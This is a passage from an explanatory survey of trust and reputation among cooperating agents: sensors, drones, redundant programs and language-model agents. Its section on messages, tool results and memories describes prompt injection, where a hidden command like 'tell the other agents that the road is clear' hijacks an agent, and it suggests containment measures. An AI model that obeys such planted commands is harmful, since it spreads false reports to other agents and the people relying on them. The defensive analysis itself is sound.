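Hallyburton and Pajic argue that prior information can break the circle. If an operator has good reason to trust some agents, they can outweigh a larger number of uncertain ones, so the method does not need an honest majority. Suppose each roadside sensor's report counts for or against the fallen tree in proportion to its trust, a simplified version of the rule, and the aggregator adds the totals to (1, 1). If a technician vouches for the working sensor, so that it starts at 0.9, and the other two start at 0.3 and contribute 0.6 between them, the tree's score is 0.54.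 But if the other two are newcomers at the neutral 0.5, they contribute 1, and the score is 0.49, just below 0.5. Priors therefore have to be strong to outweigh even two colluding sensors. They can also be wrong, and a prior that vouches for a hijacked sensor would do more harm than no prior. Hallyburton and Pajic list wrong priors as a limitation, particularly where few agents overlap.

Sparse coverage weakens any method of this kind. In Hallyburton and Pajic's illustrations, one drone's view overlaps with no other drone's, so no other drone can judge it. When two agents see the same object and one is dishonest, the evidence against each is the same. Excluding an agent's own data when judging it doesn't help, because either agent could be the dishonest one. Hallyburton and Pajic suggest two remedies for future work. A planner could send a highly trusted drone to look at whatever is in doubt.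 A drone could also compare what it sees now with what others saw earlier and predicted would enter its view.

Hallyburton and Pajic also treat the trust values as independent so that each can have its own curve, even though the method relies on those values depending on one another. They report that the updates settle quickly in practice, but they do not prove that the updates always settle or that they settle on the right answer. This matters for a system meant to work under attack, because an attacker can look for cases that a simulation with random attacks would seldom reach.

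MATE also assumes that the aggregator is honest. An attacker who takes it over can control the combined picture, whatever the trust scores are. The drone version has no aggregator, so each drone estimates trust itself from the data its neighbours send. This removes the single target, but each drone starts from its own view, so one with a faulty sensor may misjudge its neighbours, as Momani's faulty node did.

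*All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) tries to avoid trusting any vehicle in advance. Its method tests vehicles in groups against a reference built from earlier frames. Any group that contains a liar should look abnormal, so the method clears every vehicle in a group that looks normal. Suppose one of eight vehicles is lying and the program repeatedly splits the eight at random into two groups of four. An honest vehicle has a 3/7 chance of landing in the liar's group each time, so the chance that it has not been cleared after five splits is about 1.4%.

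Unlike MATE, the method is proven to find every malicious vehicle, but the proof assumes that such a vehicle never produces a normal result. The attacker who took over the roadside sensor reports truthfully on 99 days out of 100, so the method would clear him on the first of those days.

### Evidence that does not depend on agreement

If a truster judges agents by one another's reports, its reasoning is circular unless it also has evidence that those agents did not supply, such as the physical properties of their radio signals. *How Physicality Enables Trust* (Gil, Yemini and colleagues, 2023) surveys methods that use these properties to judge a sender. The direction of a signal can expose one robot posing as several, because all the supposed robots transmit from the same spot. Distance measurements can expose a device that lies about its location. Colluding reports cannot change these measurements,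 but the measurements establish only who is transmitting and from where. They would not expose a hijacked roadside sensor, which still transmits from its expected location. Gil and colleagues want an agent's behaviour to count as well as its identity.

In *A Factor Graph Model of Trust for a Collaborative Multi-Agent System*, Akbari, Yuan and colleagues (2024) base trust between robots on behaviour. Each robot plans its path and estimates its trust in the others at the same time, using factors such as whether they keep a safe distance and cooperate. The distance penalty is zero when two robots are further apart than a set limit, and grows with the shortfall when they are closer. If the limit is 2 metres, passing at 1.5 metres gives a penalty of 0.5 and passing at 1 metre gives a penalty of 1. Akbari and colleagues tested the method in simulation and with real robots crossing junctions without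 traffic lights. These tests go further than those of MATE, which used simulated attacks.

How a robot drives is good evidence of whether it will give way at the next junction, but much weaker evidence of whether its reports are true. A hijacked car can drive impeccably while deliberately omitting a cyclist from its reports, and a roadside unit does not drive, so this evidence is unavailable for it.

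*Security-Aware Sensor Fusion in Autonomy* (Hallyburton, 2025), a doctoral dissertation at Duke, proposes a further check that compares sensor reports with general knowledge of how scenes fit together, with help from large pretrained AI models. A lorry parked on a pond would look wrong even if every agent reported it. The dissertation's studies with simulators and real data show that the idea is feasible. An attacker would presumably respond by inventing only objects that fit the scene.

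Designers of drone swarms are also combining several kinds of evidence. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026) describes two recent examples. SHIELD, tested in simulated swarms under several attacks, links changing trust between drones to intrusion response and calls in a human when events require it. Lassfolk and Kari's model uses certificates to admit drones from different members of a coalition, which helps with unfamiliar drones but not with insiders. The paper's own system refuses to fuse evidence that is out of date or contradictory. This avoids averaging a true report with a false one, but an attacker who only wants to delay a mission may be able to do so by sending a contradictory report, even an unconvincing one.

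## Redundant software and agents built on language models

Several programs can catch one another's mistakes in a calculation, just as several cameras can cover a junction better than one. Huhns and his students at the University of South Carolina worked on redundant programs in the years after *Trusted Autonomy*. In *Achieving Software Robustness via Large-Scale Multiagent Systems*, Huhns, Holderfield and Zavala Gutierrez proposed using agents with "different algorithms but similar responsibilities". The algorithms have to differ because copies of one program make the same mistakes.

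Zavala Gutiérrez and Huhns, in *On Building Robust Web Service-Based Applications*, give the example of a lender who checks an applicant's credit. If one credit agency has no record of the applicant's accounts, the lender may wrongly refuse the loan. Querying several agencies would expose the gap, but not a mistake that the applicant's bank had sent to all of them. When the agencies' answers tie, Zavala Gutiérrez and Huhns suggest weighting them by factors such as speed and reputation.

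### Choosing programs by reputation

In the older method, N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification. A computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote on the answer. Turlapati and Huhns, in *Multiagent Reputation Management to Achieve Robust Software Using Redundancy*, objected that this wastes computing power, provides no rule for ties and never learns, so a program that keeps failing keeps its vote. Their 2005 alternative works as follows:

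1. A client agent picks three programs at random, with chances proportional to their reputations. A program with 60 points is three times as likely to be picked as one with 20.
2. The three programs do the task, and the client compares their answers.
3. If no answer predominates, the client picks a further program in the same way, and repeats this until one does.
4. Programs that gave the winning answer gain points, and the others lose points.

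Reputation therefore affects which programs vote, but each vote counts equally. Nobody checks the answer independently, so "correct" means agreeing with the winner.

Turlapati and Huhns combined 25 student programs that maintain a list of items and tested them on 150 lists of 100 items each. Five of the programs failed, but the combined system was always correct. With 25 hypothetical programs of varying accuracy, the system was correct 96% to 100% of the time.

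Most of these tests had no central record of reputations. The client asked "friend" agents to recommend programs, and a friend gained or lost points along with the program it recommended. When friends always recommended their highest-ranked program, the client needed fewer programs to reach agreement, but reputation became concentrated. After 100 requests in one test, two agents had 115 and 113 points and no other had more than 19. A good program that starts badly may get few chances to recover under this rule.

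In these tests a program gained 5 points for a correct answer and lost 1 for a wrong one, the reverse of Huhns and Buell's observation that trust is slow to gain and quick to lose. A program that is right only one time in five still gains 0.2 points per task on average, while one that is right nine times in ten gains 4.4. This leniency suits programs that make honest mistakes, but it would work poorly for a hijacked program, which could give five false answers for every true one without lowering its score.

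Voting can work even with poor programs if their wrong answers differ. Suppose each program is right 40% of the time, and its wrong answers are spread evenly over 100 possible values. Two programs are both right 16% of the time and give the same wrong answer 0.36% of the time. So when they agree, they are right about 98% of the time. But if a shared bug makes every failing program give the same wrong answer, two programs that agree are right only 31% of the time.

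### When errors coincide

Zavala, Huhns and García-Vega, in *Collaborative Redundant Agents*, calculate how much agreement between agents should raise confidence in their answer. In their example, three weather agents are each right 70% of the time, and all three predict rain. The probability of rain is 0.927 if their errors are independent, 0.7 if they run the same program, and 1 if they never fail together.

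The same difference can reverse a weighted vote. Suppose four programs judge whether a road is blocked, and blocked and clear are equally likely beforehand. One program is right 90% of the time and says "blocked". The other three are each right 70% of the time and say "clear". By Bayes' rule, the first program's answer alone gives odds of 9 to 1 that the road is blocked, and each of the other answers alone gives odds of 7 to 3 that it is clear.

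- If the errors are independent, the three answers together are worth odds of 12.7 to 1. This outweighs the 9 to 1 on the other side, and the road is clear with a probability of 59%.
- If the three run the same program, they supply only one answer, worth 2.3 to 1. The road is then blocked with a probability of 79%.

The individual reputations are the same in both cases, so no weighting based on them alone can give the right answer in both. The truster also needs to know how often the programs fail together.

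Zavala and Huhns, in *Analysis of coincident failing ensembles in multi-version systems*, show that whether programs fail on different inputs can matter more than how accurate each one is. Three programs that are each right 90% of the time are no better together than alone if they fail on the same inputs. But suppose three programs are right on 80, 60 and 65 inputs out of 100, and the second and third are both right on the 20 inputs that the first gets wrong. The second and third are then right on 40 and 45 of the other 80 inputs. If at least one of them is right on each of those 80, which is just possible, a majority vote is right on all 100.

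Finding out which programs fail together is laborious, because 28 programs form more than 268 million possible groups. Zavala and Huhns ran 28 student programs on 1,000 random inputs and recorded only the groups that gave the same wrong answer. Groups whose programs differed more in code complexity shared fewer failures (a correlation of −0.52), so similar complexity is some evidence of similar mistakes. They caution that small student programs may not represent commercial software.

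Reputation does not solve the problem of shared errors when the vote decides which programs were right. Suppose 5 of Turlapati and Huhns's 25 programs share a bug, and all the programs start with equal reputations. On an input that triggers the bug, a random group of three contains two or more faulty programs only 9% of the time, so the faulty programs usually lose the vote and their reputations fall. If 13 programs share the bug, they win 53% of the votes, and their reputations rise even though their answers are wrong.

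Zavala and colleagues assume that agents always do their best, so their model covers only failures of competence. Dishonesty can produce much more strongly correlated failures, because an attacker who controls several programs can make them all give the same false answer at a chosen moment.

### Trust ratings for programs that watch computers

A truster can avoid this circularity by using direct checks as well as votes. In the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's design for Cooperative Infrastructure Defense, a system for protecting computer networks, small programs called Sensors roam from computer to computer looking for signs of trouble. A program called the Sentinel stays on each computer, receives the Sensors' findings and fixes problems. Sentinels also create Sensors and pass them on. A program called the Sergeant supervises the Sentinels and answers to a person.

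*Trust Management Considerations for the Cooperative Infrastructure Defense Framework* (Maiden, 2009) recommends rating the Sentinels but not the Sensors, which are too numerous and short-lived to build a record. When a Sensor misbehaves, a cryptographic fingerprint of its code helps assign blame. If the code is unchanged, the Sentinel that created the Sensor loses reputation. If the code has changed, the blame falls on the Sentinel that last hosted the Sensor.

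In *DualTrust* (Maiden 2010), sentinels give one another passes and fails in four categories, and reputation is the weighted average of the pass rates. The table shows Maiden's example.

| What earns a pass | Weight | Passes | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing on a Sensor with its code intact | 0.4 | 3 of 3 | 0.40 |
| Giving a visiting Sensor enough computing time | 0.1 | 1 of 3 | 0.03 |
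| Stopping Sensors made by expelled Sentinels | 0.2 | 2 of 2 | 0.20 |
| Creating Sensors that behave properly | 0.3 | 2 of 2 | 0.30 |

The total is 0.93. If the Sergeant accepts only reports from Sentinels that score at least 0.85 themselves, two reporters drop out and the total falls to 0.90. This filter assumes that a Sentinel that handles Sensors well also reports honestly on others. RFSN makes the same doubtful assumption about sensor nodes.

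A Sentinel checks its neighbour's reputation before sending it a Sensor or accepting one from it. It also checks the reputation of the Sensor's creator before running the Sensor. If a Sentinel's reputation score is too low, the Sergeant can remove that Sentinel's computer from the list of those that Sensors may visit.

Maiden combines all the evidence into a single value, which she calls integrity, because any sign of poor integrity matters in a security system. But an overloaded computer may give a visiting Sensor too little computing time, which is a failure of competence. Her formula gives 0.90 to an overloaded computer that fails every test of computing time and 0.96 to a computer that tampers with one Sensor in ten, if each passes everything else.

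A separate procedure reduces this problem. Sentinels can send complaints about clearly malicious acts, such as altering a Sensor's code, straight to the Sergeant. The Sergeant considers the accuser's reputation and may expel the accused without waiting for its score to fall. The design therefore responds differently to suspected dishonesty and poor service, although its score does not distinguish between them. Maiden left building and testing the system to future work, so there are no figures for how often it would expel a healthy computer.

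### Programs written by language models

N-version programming used to be expensive because every version needed its own programmers, but language models can now write many versions cheaply. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeats a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson had 27 students each write a program for deciding whether to launch a missile interceptor. Ron and colleagues gave the original specification to coding agents built on 23 models and had each agent write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed a screening test of 200 inputs, and the researchers then ran those on a million random inputs.

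Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, whereas independent errors would have produced about 115 such cases. For the students in 1986, the figures were 1,255 and 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post comparing the two experiments.

Writing the programs in different languages did little to make their errors differ. Shape of Code counts 426 inputs on which at least two Pascal programs failed, 424 for Python and 424 for Rust. There were only 429 shared failures in total, so on at least 416 inputs, two or more programs must have failed in every language. Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, which all the agents worked from, as the students had. Shape of Code describes the idea that a common specification causes common mistakes as a frequent suspicion, with no known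 published study that tests it.

Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But if the errors had been independent, the average group would have failed on fewer than one input. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed, and the rest failed on about 416 inputs on average, slightly more than the average single program. Some groups never failed because they contained two flawless programs, which always form a majority.

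The screening test also shows that a short record is weak evidence about rare errors. A program that fails on 387 inputs in a million has a 93% chance of passing 200 random tests, so a truster that had checked 200 of its answers would probably have seen no mistakes.

These agents used different models, some of them related. Copies of a single model probably share even more errors because they have the same training, though randomness in their output makes them differ a little. Suppose each copy is wrong 10% of the time, half of those errors come from questions that every copy gets wrong, and the rest are independent. A majority vote of three copies is then wrong 5.8% of the time, compared with 2.8% if all their errors were independent. A vote of a thousand copies is still wrong 5% of the time.

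### Messages, tool results and memories

The coding agents in this experiment worked alone, but agents built on language models can also work in teams. They send one another messages, call tools (programs that search a database or query a camera, for example) and save notes as memories for later tasks. A message, tool or memory can mislead an agent through a failure of competence or of integrity, as the table shows for a team that plans van routes.

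| What the agent receives | A failure of competence | A failure of integrity |
|---|---|---|
| A message from another agent | The other agent's model mistakes a shadow for a tree | The toll company has told its agent to steer vans away from the free road |
| A tool result | The tool queries a camera on the wrong road | The tool's owner returns false data |
| A memory | A summary leaves out that the report came from a foggy night | An attacker has planted a false note |

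Provenance, the record of an item's origin, helps to find the fault, but like a valid signature, it doesn't show that the item is true. For example, if a tool queries the frozen camera and stores "clear" in the team's memory, the note is authentic but wrong.

Provenance is more useful for counting independent evidence. Suppose the sensor behind the note is right 75% of the time, and the road is equally likely to be blocked or clear beforehand. Five agents read the note, and each tells the navigation agent that the road is clear. If the navigation agent treats the five messages as independent, it calculates a 99.6% probability that the road is clear, but the correct probability is 75%. Huhns and Buell's "come-from" tree would show that all five messages go back to one sensor. The software around the model should attach this provenance record automatically, because a language model asked to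 name its sources can invent them.

Language models are also open to prompt injection, a danger that the older trust models did not have to consider. A language model reads instructions and data as the same kind of text, so it may follow a command hidden in a web page or message, such as "tell the other agents that the road is clear". Discounting limits the harm from a doubtful report when the report is only evidence, but it does not stop the model from following a command in the text. A better protection is to limit what an agent can do after reading text from a doubtful source, for example by not letting it write to the team's memory.

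If an agent obeys a hidden command, a truster should treat this as a failure of integrity, as with the altered image-recognition program, and exclude the agent until its owner has removed the command. Otherwise the agent may pass the command on to the others.

### What a reputation should attach to

Many of the older methods still work for language-model agents, including Beta scores for each topic and direct checks of work that is easy to verify. The incentive models work less well, partly because future business matters mainly to the agent's owner. The games in *Interactive Benchmarks* also showed that language models do not reliably cooperate more when they expect longer dealings.

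The main difficulty is deciding what a score describes. An agent's owner can replace its underlying model without changing the agent's name, and the old record then no longer describes the current system. A cautious truster could keep a tenth of the evidence after each change. A record of 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones would shrink to 9 and 1. The score would fall only from 0.89 to 0.83, but confidence in it would fall much further, so a few new results could change the score quickly.

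Agents can also get new names easily. In one of Turlapati and Huhns's tests, the listed agents had a total of 1,227 reputation points after 150 requests, and every agent on the client's first list had started with 1 point. If the system were open and admitted newcomers with 1 point each, an attacker could register 1,227 copies of a program and hold half of all the points. Since reputation determines who votes, the copies would win about half the votes, and each win would earn them more points. To prevent this, a designer could limit newcomers' share of the votes, or require each agent to name an owner and give all of that owner's agents a single shared reputation.

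However, grouping agents by owner only deals with failures of integrity, because the owner controls what they report. Shared mistakes are more likely to come from a shared model. If three independent, honest firms run agents on the same model, one ambiguous question may mislead all of them. If the toll company runs three agents on three different models, their mistakes may differ, but the company can tell them all to give the same false report.

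A truster should therefore record both the owner and the model behind each answer. Suppose five agents report a clear road. Three run the same model for different owners, and the other two run different models for the toll company. The five answers come from three models and four owners, so they protect less well than five independent reports would against either a model's errors or an owner's dishonesty. The message does not show which model produced it, so the truster has to rely on what the owner discloses.
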